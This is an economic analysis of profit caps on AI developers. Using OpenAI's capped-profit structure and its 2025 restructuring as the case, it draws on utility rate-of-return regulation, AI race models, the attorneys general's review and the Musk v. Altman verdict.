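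Another argument for caps is that they might slow the race between developers to build advanced AI. If the winner stands to make trillions of dollars, every company has a reason to cut corners to get there first. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) tested a version of this idea mathematically. Under a Windfall Clause, developers promise to give away a large share of any extremely large profits.

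The analysis starts from a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each company has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system won't cause a disaster. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the company with the highest score wins. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*. Here *e* is "enmity", or how much a company minds losing, and when it equals 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

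Take two companies that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can stay behind and expect (1 − e)s. Or it can cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, win the race and expect about s − Δ. It will overtake if s − Δ is more than (1 − e)s. So the most safety the leader can afford without losing its lead is:

s = Δ / e (or 1, if Δ is larger than *e*)

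With a lead of 0.2 and enmity (dislike of losing) of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. A smaller lead or greater enmity makes disaster more likely.

Now let both companies promise to give away a share τ of the prize. Let *d* be how much they dislike seeing that money go to good causes, on a scale where 0 means they like it as much as keeping the money and 1 means it is as bad as a disaster. The winner's prize is now worth 1 − τd, and the leader chooses its safety as if enmity had fallen to:

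e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

In the example, if *d* is 0.4:

| Share of the prize given away | Enmity after the pledge | Chance of disaster | Winner's expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 60% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 36% | 0.51 |
| 71% | 0.20 | 0% | 0.71 |

The winner does better by giving away most of the prize, because it is much more likely to survive to enjoy the rest. The pledge makes the race safer because the loser benefits from the donated money as much as the winner does, which makes losing less bad. Shrinking the prize would not make the race safer by itself. A smaller prize gives a company less to gain by winning but also less to lose in a disaster, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. So if the companies see no value in the donations, *d* is 1 and the formula gives the original enmity, however much they pledge.

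A cap therefore slows a race only if rivals value what the profits above the cap would fund. OpenAI promised those profits to its own nonprofit, and Google's shareholders may have considered this little better than OpenAI's investors keeping the money.

Bova and colleagues found that companies would often want to join such a clause. In a race between two companies with a typical level of danger and an enmity of 0.5, the companies would rather pledge the whole prize than have no clause, as long as *d* is at most about 0.4. In more dangerous races, they would join even if they disliked the donations more. A company that later discovers it is ahead would like to weaken its pledge, but would usually still prefer the pledge to no clause.

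These results depend on strong conditions. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and the companies must believe that the winner will pay, although a company with that much money and technology might be able to obstruct the courts. The model also assumes that there is a single winner, that a disaster hurts every company equally, and that companies respond precisely to small changes in what they expect to gain. This last assumption makes eliminating the danger completely look easier than it would be.

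### Uncapped rivals and other reasons to race

OpenAI was the only large developer with a cap, so its case did not meet the condition that everyone joins. In the two-company model, if the leader alone promises half the prize, the chance of disaster falls only from 60% to 56%, because the follower can still keep the whole prize by overtaking. If the follower alone makes the promise, it has less reason to overtake, and the chance falls to 47%. But a third company that was just as close behind and had promised nothing would raise the chance back to 60%.

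Rivals without a cap have strong financial reasons not to slow down. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, Samsung lost over $120 billion in market value because investors worried that it was falling behind in AI. If a capped developer spends six months testing a system and its competitors don't, the public may get a competitor's untested system first.

OpenAI, the company with the cap, started the commercial race by releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. This suggests that a cap of that size had little effect on the decision that did most to speed up the industry. It isn't strong evidence against caps in general, because OpenAI investors' returns were still far below the limit.

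Money may not have been the main motive. Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI, so a limit on investors' returns could not have changed what he stood to gain. Founders also want to be famous, to have power over an important technology, or to make sure that it turns out well. The last motive can be the hardest to restrain, because someone who thinks their rivals are reckless has a reason to race even if they would earn nothing by winning.

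Bova and colleagues allow the prize to include economic power, but they assume that the winner can give part of it away. A company can do that with its profits but not with the credit for having built AGI first. Suppose half of the enmity in the example is about fame and power. Even if both companies gave away all the money and were delighted with how the nonprofit spent it, enmity would still be 0.25 and the chance of disaster 20%.

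### When extra spending on safety is worth the money

A cap might also improve safety by leading a firm to pad its costs. Alchian and Kessel included safer jobs among the comforts they expected at utilities, and a capped developer might be similarly generous to its safety researchers. The extra spending would be wasted if the research achieved nothing, but an uncapped company probably spends too little on safety, because other people bear much of the harm.

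Suppose a testing program costs $100 million and prevents expected losses of $30 million to the developer and $150 million to everyone else. It is clearly worth doing, but an uncapped owner would lose $70 million by paying for it. An owner who keeps only 18 cents of each dollar of profit, the share a utility keeps when its next rate case is three years away, would lose $12.6 million. That owner might accept the smaller loss for reasons of conscience or reputation.

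The same owner would lose only $18 million on a $100 million program that prevented nothing. The cap makes both programs cheap for the owner, but it also makes a bigger model or a nicer office cheap. The public therefore benefits only if the people in charge want to prevent harm and can tell which programs work.

*Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence, 1975) suggested that rate-of-return regulation of utilities may have advantages when a monopoly chooses its quality as well as its price. *Rate of Return Regulation and Product Variety* (Besanko, 1988) found in a theoretical model that this regulation raises the quality every customer gets. In the model, some customers get more quality than is worth paying for, but customers as a whole are better off.

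But utilities favor some kinds of quality over others. As Knowledge Problem's *Regulation and Utility Performance* points out, they earn a profit on capital but not on trimming trees. A utility that wants to prevent power cuts therefore has a reason to bury its lines even when trimming branches would be enough. Managers at a capped developer might likewise prefer safety projects that need a huge amount of computing power or that also make their models more capable over a small team that looks for reasons to delay a release.

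Once OpenAI's investors had reached their caps, any extra safety spending would have come out of money that would otherwise have gone to the nonprofit. The nonprofit could have used that money to pay safety researchers outside the company, who would have had less reason to tell OpenAI's managers what they wanted to hear. The company's extra spending would have been a benefit only if its own researchers, who had better access to its models, prevented more harm than outsiders could have for the same money.

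## When caps are raised or removed

A profit cap limits profits only if it is still in force when the company earns enough to reach it. OpenAI removed its cap before earning that much. People who agree to a cap often want different terms a few years later. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which one side makes a promise it will later prefer to break and the other side can foresee this.

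### Two opposite fears

Investors in a utility fear that regulators will cut their return once the money is spent. The example electricity company can't dig up its wires and sell them in another state. It will keep supplying power as long as customers cover its $320 million a year of operating costs and taxes. A commission that cut its revenue from $450 million to $320 million would save customers $130 million a year, and service would continue until the network wore out.

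Investors who expected this would never fund the network. If they thought it merely possible, they would ask for a higher return to make up for the risk. Let *q* be the chance that the commission later allows them no return at all. Leaving aside the loss of the capital itself, they need a promised return of:

s = r / (1 − q)

If *r* is 7% and *q* is one in eight, investors need 8%. Part of the gap between the allowed return and the cost of capital may therefore compensate investors for the risk that a promise made to them will be broken.

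They have some reason for distrust. Duquesne Light, a Pennsylvania utility, spent about $35 million on nuclear plants that it and its partners canceled in 1980. Two years later the state passed a law that kept utilities from charging customers for plants that never ran. The US Supreme Court upheld the result in 1989, because the company's overall return was still reasonable.

The public fears that someone will loosen the cap just as it starts to bind. A lifetime cap is especially vulnerable. It costs investors almost nothing while the company is small, so they have little reason to fight it. Once it would send large sums to the public, they have much to gain from removing it.

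The party protecting the public may also want to renegotiate the deal. Suppose a capped developer would distribute $300 billion without new investment. Holders of capped claims would get $275 billion, and its nonprofit would get the remaining $25 billion. New investors offer enough to raise the total to $1 trillion, but only if the cap is removed and everyone gets ordinary stock. If the nonprofit receives a quarter of the stock, it gets $250 billion, ten times as much as before.

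But if the nonprofit had refused, the new investors might have accepted capped claims of $200 billion, leaving a residual of $525 billion. Whether the nonprofit made a good deal depends on whether the investors would have walked away, which only they know.

### How utility caps hold, and how they drift

A utility and its investors can't agree between themselves to remove the cap. State law has the commission set prices, and either the company or its customers can appeal the commission's decision in a rate case. These rules protect the company and its customers against sudden changes, but protect them less against gradual ones.

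One cause of drift is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal outcome, because companies have more at stake than any one customer. If the example company's return is one percentage point too high, its shareholders gain $10 million a year, or $25 from each of 400,000 households. The company will hire lawyers and lobbyists to keep the $10 million, while few households will read about the case.

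Regulatory capture is occasionally criminal. FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, admitted in a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors that it had paid $4.3 million to Sam Randazzo shortly before he became chair of the state's utility commission. In November 2019 the commission dropped a requirement that FirstEnergy's utilities file a rate case in 2024, which the company had feared would reduce its revenue. The commission restored the requirement after Randazzo resigned. He denied wrongdoing and died before his trial. The favor was to postpone the next review, which did not require raising the allowed return.

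Slow adjustment can have the same effect without any misconduct. Suppose the cost of capital falls from 7% to 5% over several years, while the commission lowers the allowed return only from 8% to 7.5%. The company's surplus on a $1,000 million rate base rises from $10 million a year to $25 million, even though the commission lowered the cap. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's finding that allowed returns rise faster than they fall suggests this is common.

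OpenAI's cap was less protected than a utility's, because the parties could amend their contracts without a hearing and the public relied on the nonprofit's board to object. After the board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft, the largest investor under the cap, helped choose the next board. According to Luciano-Adams, Satya Nadella acknowledged at the 2026 trial that he had vetoed some proposed directors and approved others. He said he had mostly proposed general business leaders because he thought the board's problem was immaturity rather than safety. Bret Taylor, who now chairs the board, pointed out that the outgoing directors technically appointed the new ones. Even so, a utility that could veto candidates for its own commission would have largely captured its regulator.

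### Funding that depended on a new structure

OpenAI first loosened its cap in January 2023, when it agreed on the escalator with Microsoft. Four months later, Altman told a US Senate committee in written testimony that profits were "capped by binding legal commitments". This was true, but those commitments already allowed the cap to rise over time.

Investors in OpenAI's next large funding round, in October 2024, put in $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, on the condition that the company restructure within two years. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company that led the following round, set a deadline of the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman*. Parmy Olson noted in a column republished by Advisor Perspectives that SoftBank could reduce its investment from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't become a for-profit company.

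OpenAI said in an April 2025 court filing that some investors could back out of funding commitments, and others could demand their money back with interest, if it failed to "simplify its capital structure". According to press reports, this meant removing the cap, though OpenAI didn't say so in the filing. If so, OpenAI had in effect made a commitment that contradicted its earlier commitment to the cap, and keeping the cap would cost it billions of dollars that it had already received or was counting on.

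On December 27, 2024, OpenAI published its first restructuring plan. It largely confirmed what Reuters had reported in September, before the funding round closed. The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares because, OpenAI said, investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" when a company seeks so much money. The nonprofit would receive shares but give up control of the business, and would run charitable projects in health care, education and science. The announcement did not mention what would happen to the profit caps.

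### The critics' letter and the revised plan

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court to block the plan, since they supervise charities on the public's behalf. In April 2025 a group of former OpenAI employees, law professors and others urged them to stop it in a letter published by Not For Private Gain (2025). The signatories included the Nobel Prize-winning economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

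The letter describes the 2019 structure as OpenAI's way of binding itself in advance. OpenAI had foreseen that it might be tempted to put investors ahead of its mission, and had written in its announcement that it was committed to the mission "regardless of how the world evolves". In the signatories' view, investor pressure was a poor reason to abandon the structure, because OpenAI had designed it to withstand that pressure. They warned that lifting the cap could transfer massive wealth from humanity to shareholders, and asked the attorneys general to obtain OpenAI's own estimates of the value of profits above the cap.

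Their main concern, however, was control. They argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control of a company that might build AGI. Control was probably the right priority if they had to choose. It also meant that OpenAI could meet their strongest objection without keeping the cap.

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that it would remove its cap on returns. Under its revised plan, the nonprofit would keep control of the company and become a large shareholder, and everyone would hold ordinary stock. OpenAI said it had revised the plan after talking to civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

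Ten days later, responding to a separate petition against its plans, OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's attorney general that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations". It added that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because of its unusual governance. Bloomberg had reported that the October 2024 round attracted more money than OpenAI accepted. Both could be true, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much money the old structure was costing the company.

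### One dominant developer or many

In the letter that accompanied the revised plan, Altman wrote that OpenAI was dropping the cap because the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many good AGI companies.

Competition makes enormous profits less likely, and it could keep OpenAI's profits too low for a cap to matter. In the earlier example, an observer in 2019 saw a 1% chance that OpenAI would distribute $10 trillion, which made the residual worth $97.5 billion on average. If five developers shared the $10 trillion equally, OpenAI would distribute $2 trillion and the residual would be worth $17.5 billion on average, less than a fifth as much. But $2 trillion is still eight times the capped claims of $250 billion.

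Investors would have had no financial reason to object to the cap if they had thought it would never limit their returns. Masayoshi Son, chief executive of SoftBank, one of those investors, said in late 2024 that four companies would make trillion-dollar profits from AI and that he wanted SoftBank to be one of them. Olson's column quotes this as a sign of what SoftBank hoped to get from OpenAI.

Altman's sentence makes more sense as a point about raising money. A single dominant developer could tell investors and staff to accept a cap or miss out on AGI. Once Google, Anthropic and xAI were offering uncapped returns, OpenAI had to compete with them. OpenAI makes this argument in its court filing, noting that every significant competitor could offer conventional equity.

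Not For Private Gain responds that OpenAI always knew its structure would put it at a disadvantage. A charity may accept a disadvantage that a company would not, and OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first and to help that project instead. If OpenAI's mission is to make AGI go well, winning the race helps only if OpenAI would be a better winner than its rivals. The signatories thought OpenAI's nonprofit duties were the main reason to believe it would be.

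This shows that competition alone didn't justify removing the cap. But a developer that can't raise money can't do much to make AGI go well either, and would leave no residual. It also matters whether OpenAI could have raised the money with a looser cap. SoftBank invested at a valuation of $300 billion, so a tenfold cap on its investment would have bound only once OpenAI was worth around $3 trillion. No published document shows that OpenAI offered investors such a cap.

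### The attorneys general

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, reviewed OpenAI's restructuring for over a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She asked whether the profit motive would dilute the company's safety mission, whether the nonprofit would keep control, and whether the nonprofit was treated fairly in the exchange, according to the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*.

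On October 28, 2025, Jennings issued a "statement of no objection". Her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, had reached an agreement with OpenAI the day before. According to that agreement (California Department of Justice, 2025), OpenAI gave formal notice of the transaction on October 10 and 13, although Bonta's office had been investigating for about a year and a half.

The two offices obtained 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares with the original plan. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release. The company must give both offices 21 days' notice before it narrows the nonprofit's rights, and its senior executives must be available to meet with the offices every quarter.

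None of the concessions restored the cap, but the nonprofit did get a larger stake than it might have. In January 2025, press reports put its planned share at about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation. It ended up with 26%, worth about $130 billion. Some of the dollar increase came from OpenAI's rising value, and it isn't clear how much of the rest was due to the attorneys general.

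Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the first plan, but could not judge whether the nonprofit had received a fair price. OpenAI had not published the terms of its caps or the details of the nonprofit's warrant, though the attorneys general may have seen both in private. In a rate case, outside experts could have checked the figures before the commission decided. Most of the terms became public at the trial in 2026, months after the capped claims ceased to exist.

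Some critics doubt that the nonprofit's control means much. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control "is illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the company. At the time of the exchange, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. The attorneys general required that, within a year, a second director sit only on the nonprofit's board.

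They can still go to court if OpenAI breaks its agreements. California's office has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), a commentary by two members of a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawsuit was the other chance to reverse the exchange. Musk had donated about $38 million to OpenAI in its early years. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly, and Microsoft of helping them. He asked the court to undo the 2025 restructuring and make OpenAI and Microsoft give up their gains, which his expert put at $79 billion to $135 billion. These figures come from Compass Lexecon (2026), a consulting firm that worked for OpenAI on the case.

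The jury heard conflicting evidence about whether the nonprofit had been treated fairly. David Schizer, testifying for Musk, criticized the nonprofit's terms. John Coates, a Harvard law professor testifying for OpenAI, replied that Schizer had no quantitative analysis behind some of his opinions, Local News Matters reported. Another defense expert, Daniel Hemel, testified that 92 of the 100 largest American charities have for-profit subsidiaries, and that most of the charities he examined had less control over their subsidiaries than OpenAI's nonprofit did. Hemel's evidence shows that the structure was not unusual, but it has little bearing on the price of removing the cap.

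On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for about two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). They therefore didn't have to choose between the experts. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk had sued in August 2024, and The Ringer (2026) reports that the time limits were two and three years and that the judge saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding.

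The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) reproduced, contains answers only to the questions about timing, so the verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke a promise or whether the nonprofit got a fair price. Musk complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

Two- or three-year deadlines for suing work poorly for a lifetime cap. Someone might loosen the cap a decade before it would limit returns, when the loss to the public still looks hypothetical, and the right to sue could expire before anyone knows whether the change mattered. Courts often count the deadline from when a plaintiff could have discovered the problem, which helps if the terms were secret. Most members of the public could not sue over a charity's assets anyway, so they must rely on the attorneys general.

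### What the nonprofit gave up and what it received

OpenAI defends the exchange by saying that the nonprofit swapped a distant claim for a large stake it can use now. When the exchange closed, Taylor said the nonprofit "now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The nonprofit plans to spend $25 billion on health research and protecting society from AI risks.

The nonprofit's stake is fairly easy to sell, and will be easier to sell if OpenAI lists its shares. Bracy notes that the nonprofit's control comes from a separate Class N share, so it could sell all of its ordinary stock and still choose the board. It made only about $41 million in grants in 2025 and held about $167 billion in stock at the end of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), though it had held the stock for only two months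 by then.

For a rough comparison, suppose OpenAI distributed its entire $852 billion value at once in 2026, and all the capped claims, $275 billion in total, had risen by 20% twice, to $396 billion. These figures are illustrative and leave out the warrant and inflation adjustments.

| Holder | With the caps | With ordinary stock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit, residual | $456 billion | None |
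| Nonprofit, own capped claim or stock | $9 billion | $222 billion |
| Microsoft | $132 billion | $230 billion |
| Employees and other investors | $255 billion | $400 billion |
| Total | $852 billion | $852 billion |

On these assumptions, the nonprofit gave up $465 billion for $222 billion, and the other holders gained the difference. If Microsoft's 2023 claim of $60 billion had been the only one to rise, the residual would have been larger, at $551 billion.

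The comparison may overstate the loss because investors who valued OpenAI at $852 billion were buying stock without a cap. If OpenAI had kept its cap, it might have raised less money and be worth less today. Assuming capped claims of $396 billion, the nonprofit is better off with its stock if keeping the cap would have reduced OpenAI's value by more than 28%, to less than about $610 billion. That is quite possible given the conditions that investors set in 2024 and 2025.

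The capped column also omits the investors who arrived after January 2023. Their terms are mostly unknown, but they would have expected a return on the tens of billions of dollars they supplied. The $6.6 billion invested in October 2024 bought about 4% of the company at its valuation then, and SoftBank's $30 billion bought about 10%. If those investors had kept an uncapped 14% of everything, they would have taken $119 billion, and the residual would have fallen to about $337 billion. The stock column already includes them, though new share sales may since have reduced the nonprofit's 26%. OpenAI's representatives testified in 2026 that the nonprofit's stake was approaching $200 billion, somewhat less than $222 billion.

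Waiting would have cost the nonprofit even more. OpenAI is still losing money and can't distribute $852 billion now. Suppose that its value grows by 12% a year, that investors also discount future money at 12%, and that the capped claims keep rising by 20%. If OpenAI pays everyone after *n* years, then in billions of dollars:

Nonprofit's share in today's value = 852 − 387 × (1.2 / 1.12)^n

The 387 is the capped claims of everyone except the nonprofit.

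| Years until payment | Nonprofit's share with the caps, in today's value | Its stock, in today's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $465 billion | $222 billion |
| 5 | $305 billion | $222 billion |
| 7 | $224 billion | $222 billion |
| 10 | $80 billion | $222 billion |

The nonprofit would therefore do better with the stock if it had to wait more than about seven years. This helps defend the exchange, but it is equally a reason to criticize the escalator.

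The exchange also looked fairer when it happened. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion in October 2025, and the capped claims had risen at most once, to $330 billion. Under the caps, the nonprofit would have received about $177 billion. It received $130 billion in stock instead, and by the end of the year it also held rights to more shares, presumably the warrant, worth $26.8 billion. The remaining gap of about $20 billion is small compared with the uncertainty in these numbers.

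These figures treat OpenAI's value as certain, which understates what the residual was worth. If $852 billion is the average of a 50% chance of nothing and a 50% chance of $1,704 billion, the nonprofit's stock is still worth $222 billion on average, but its share under the caps rises from $465 billion to about $658 billion, because capped holders get nothing beyond their limits in the better outcome.

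The nonprofit does better with its 26% of the stock than it would have under the caps if OpenAI is only moderately successful. If the company distributes $300 billion, the nonprofit will receive $78 billion, compared with at most $9 billion under the caps. But if OpenAI builds AGI and distributes $10 trillion, the nonprofit will receive $2.6 trillion plus whatever the warrant adds, compared with about $9.6 trillion under the caps if OpenAI had paid everyone at the 2026 targets.

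## Repairs tried on utilities, and which would work for AI developers

Regulators have known about most of these problems for decades. They have mostly tried to fix them by giving a company some reason to save money without letting it keep everything it earns.

### Price caps

In 1983, as the British government prepared to sell British Telecom, the economist Stephen Littlechild recommended capping its prices instead of its profits. Under his formula, a company's average price can rise each year by no more than inflation minus X, where X is a percentage the regulator sets for several years at a time. British Telecom's first X was 3%, so if inflation was 5%, it could raise its average price by up to 2%.

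The years between reviews work like regulatory lag with a fixed length, so the longer a cap lasts, the more reason the company has to cut costs. Netz reports that under price caps on telephone service, productivity and investment rose, prices held steady or fell slightly, and quality did not decline. One study found that AT&T's prices were 7% to 10% lower in states that capped them than in states that regulated the company's return, although the study ignored differences between the states' schemes.

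A company can also save money by letting its service get worse, which amounts to a hidden price increase. A direct penalty for poor service can help, as it seems to have done with American power cuts. Norway deducts what power cuts are estimated to cost customers from the revenue its grid companies may collect, so a company that skimps on maintenance may lose more than it saves.

The regulator also has to leave the cap alone. Netz reports that in June 1995 Littlechild, Britain's electricity regulator, decided to revise the caps on local networks only two months after setting them, partly because the companies had turned out to be richer than expected. If companies expect high profits to trigger an early review, they have a reason to waste money to look less profitable.

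For AI, the main difficulty would be choosing X. If training costs halve every eight months, as in the estimate Goldstein and Salib cited, they fall by about 65% a year. Suppose that the whole cost of providing a given level of service fell that fast, that the price started equal to the cost, and that there was no inflation. After three years, the price would be nearly three times the cost with an X of 50%, and about a third of the cost with an X of 75%. Netz describes simulations in which price caps did worse than cost-based regulation when costs were very uncertain, because the regulator had to set the cap high enough to keep an unlucky company in business.

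The developer could also meet a price cap by quietly answering questions with a smaller model, or by testing less before a release. The cap would also leave less for a nonprofit, because the benefit would go to customers as lower prices, which competition already provides to some extent.

### Letting investors keep a fifth of the excess

The sliding scale that Parliament wrote into many gas companies' Acts in the 1870s let shareholders earn more if the company cut its price. London's Gas Light and Coke Company could pay a 10% dividend at a standard price of 45 pence per thousand cubic feet. For each penny it took off the price, it could pay another quarter of a percentage point, so a price of 37 pence allowed a dividend of 12%. Shareholders could therefore earn more without enlarging the company's capital. The scale also cut dividends when prices rose, and during the First World War coal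 became so expensive that Parliament had to relax the scale.

Under modern earnings sharing, a company keeps all its profit up to a threshold and a share of any profit above it. In 1992, 22 of the 48 states with regional Bell telephone companies combined a price cap with profit sharing, according to Netz. One study of American telephone companies found that price caps alone raised efficiency after a delay, that price caps with profit sharing raised it less but immediately, and that profit sharing alone reduced it. Profit sharing also requires the regulator to measure profit, so a company can still gain by inflating its rate base or overpaying an affiliate.

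In the earlier example of a developer with $120 billion of revenue and $100 billion of necessary costs, 5% padding cut the nonprofit's money from $20 billion to $15 billion. If the investors could keep 20% of the excess and prevented all the padding, they would collect $4 billion and the nonprofit would get $16 billion. If they kept the same share but prevented none of the padding, the nonprofit would get $12 billion.

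A 20% share of savings discourages only the most wasteful padding. An owner who keeps 20 cents of each dollar saved will give up office comforts they value at 10 cents per dollar spent, but not those they value at 40 cents. Under a hard cap, the owner would give up neither.

If sharing stops the padding completely, the nonprofit gains when:

Waste prevented > investors' share × excess without waste

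Giving investors 20% of a $20 billion excess costs $4 billion and saves $5 billion. If revenue rose to $500 billion while costs stayed the same, the 20% would cost $80 billion and still save only $5 billion. The investors' percentage should therefore fall as the excess grows, as it did in some of the telephone schemes.

Sharing also weakens any caution the cap produced. In the earlier example, a risky release would let a company distribute either $1 trillion or nothing, and investors could collect at most $275 billion. If they also keep 20% of the excess, they collect $420 billion when the release succeeds. The table gives the highest chance of disaster that investors would accept if they cared only about money.

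| What the company would distribute without the release | Hard cap | Cap with a 20% share above it | No cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 billion | 93% | 95% | 98% |
| $100 billion | 64% | 76% | 90% |
| $200 billion | 27% | 52% | 80% |
| $275 billion | 0% | 35% | 72.5% |

Letting investors keep 20% of returns above the cap reduces caution most when they are close to their full target, which is where the hard cap worked best. A developer whose cap exists mainly for safety should probably keep the hard cap and accept some padded costs. If the cap is meant to raise money for the public, giving investors a small share is a reasonable way to discourage padding, and it leaves them with slightly less to gain from abolishing the cap.

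### Refusing to pay for bad investments

A commission can keep a plant out of the rate base if the plant was unnecessary or a cheaper alternative existed. The usual examples are nuclear power stations. Netz notes that commissions have let several utilities go bankrupt because of such disallowances, which must have made other companies think harder before building.

But a disallowance can make overcapitalization worse. *Disallowances and overcapitalization in the U.S. electric utility industry*, a 2009 article published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, pointed out that a disallowance lowers the return a company earns on its investment. In the Averch–Johnson model, a lower return increases overcapitalization as long as the return stays above the cost of capital. Suppose a commission allows 10% but disallows a fifth of all plant, good and bad alike. The company then earns 8% on what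 it actually spent. In the earlier example, where the cost of capital was 7%, that raises its extra capital per worker from 40% to 75%. If the commission disallowed two-fifths, the company would earn 6%, less than its cost of capital, and would avoid building anything.

A commission that could identify the wasteful plants and disallow only those would not cause this problem. The result also depends on the textbook prediction that companies hold more capital when their return falls, but Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found the opposite at real utilities. The result is a better argument for making disallowances carefully than for giving them up.

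A nonprofit could fairly easily use disallowances to protect the base of a multiple cap. If an investor supplied computing power and asked for $1 billion of credit, the nonprofit could check what the same computing would cost elsewhere and refuse to credit anything above that price.

Reviewing a developer's spending after the fact would be much harder. Reviewers who punished failed training runs would push the company toward dull projects sure to produce something. They might also undervalue safety research, since it is hard to show that it prevented an accident.

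### One budget for capital and operating costs

From 2013, Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, stopped treating the networks' capital and operating spending differently. It set a budget for each company's total spending and added to the company's rate base a fixed share of whatever it spent, whether on cables or wages. The water regulator, Ofwat, adopted a similar approach from 2015.

Suppose the fixed share is 60% and the allowed return is three percentage points above the cost of capital. A company that spends $100 million on a substation adds $60 million to its rate base and earns a surplus of $1.8 million a year. It earns the same surplus if it spends the $100 million paying factories to use less power at busy hours. Under ordinary American rules, it would earn a surplus of $3 million a year on the substation and none on the payments.

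This removes the preference for capital, but companies still have a reason to spend more on everything. British regulators therefore make companies bear part of any overspending, often about half, and let them keep a similar share of any saving. Most energy networks spent less than their budgets in the first years of the scheme and earned more than Ofgem had expected. The companies may have become more careful with money, or Ofgem may have set the budgets too high.

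OpenAI's cap didn't need this repair, because it never rewarded spending on chips more than spending on salaries. Under a utility-style limit, treating both kinds of spending equally would remove a developer's incentive to buy the computers it now rents. But the regulator would still have to set the total budget, and it would have little idea how much computing a developer should buy.

### Separating a developer from its suppliers

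The surest way to stop owners from profiting through an affiliate is to make them sell it. In 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies and kept its equipment factories. The local companies then bought more equipment from rivals such as Northern Telecom. This suggests that common ownership had influenced their choices, although digital exchanges were also changing the market.

If the owners keep both companies, regulators can audit the prices they charge each other. A common American rule limits what a utility may pay an affiliate to the affiliate's cost or the market price, whichever is lower. This would prevent the overpriced transformer sale in the earlier example.

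*After the AI Crash* (2026), a set of proposals for Congress, recommends full separation in AI, modeled on the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated commercial banks from investment banks. Companies that develop AI models could not own data centers, cloud services or chip businesses, though they could still buy from them. Microsoft would spin off Azure, and Amazon's cloud company would give up its shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. The main aim is to stop suppliers from feeding a speculative boom by funding their own customers.

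For a capped developer, separation would also solve two problems that an audit can't. An investor with no cloud business would not gain from a risky release that increased demand for computing, and it could not accept a low cap in exchange for a profitable supply contract. But cloud companies are among the few investors able to supply tens of billions of dollars. *After the AI Crash* treats the loss of this money as healthy discipline, because developers would have to persuade investors who weren't also selling to them. A capped developer might not find enough investors of this kind to replace the lost money.

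A nonprofit that needed a cloud company's money could instead count the investor's profits from computing and licenses toward the investor's target return. Auditors would have to estimate those profits, and the investor would have a strong incentive to understate them, but a rough estimate would still be better than leaving them out.

### Laffont and Tirole's menus

In 1986 the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole explained why regulators have to choose between encouraging thrift and keeping profits low. A regulator can see what a company spends, but when spending is low, it can't tell how much is due to hard work and how much to luck, such as easy terrain.

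Suppose a company's costs are $100 million a year if its territory is easy to serve and $105 million if it is difficult, and the regulator thinks the two are equally likely. In either territory the managers can save $10 million, but the effort is as unpleasant to them as losing $5 million. They make the easiest savings first, so the effort of saving the first $5 million is only as unpleasant as losing $1.25 million. The company has to be paid enough to cover its costs and compensate its managers for their effort.

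| Contract | Customers pay if territory is easy | Customers pay if territory is difficult | Average | Excess profit if territory is easy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repay all costs | $100 million | $105 million | $102.5 million | None |
| One fixed price | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million | $5 million |
| A menu of two contracts | $97.5 million | $101.25 million | $99.4 million | $2.5 million |
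| If the regulator knew the territory | $95 million | $100 million | $97.5 million | None |

A company that recovers all its costs makes no excess profit, but it also doesn't cut those costs. A fixed price makes managers find every saving, but it has to be high enough to cover the costs of serving difficult territory, so a company with easier territory earns an extra $5 million.

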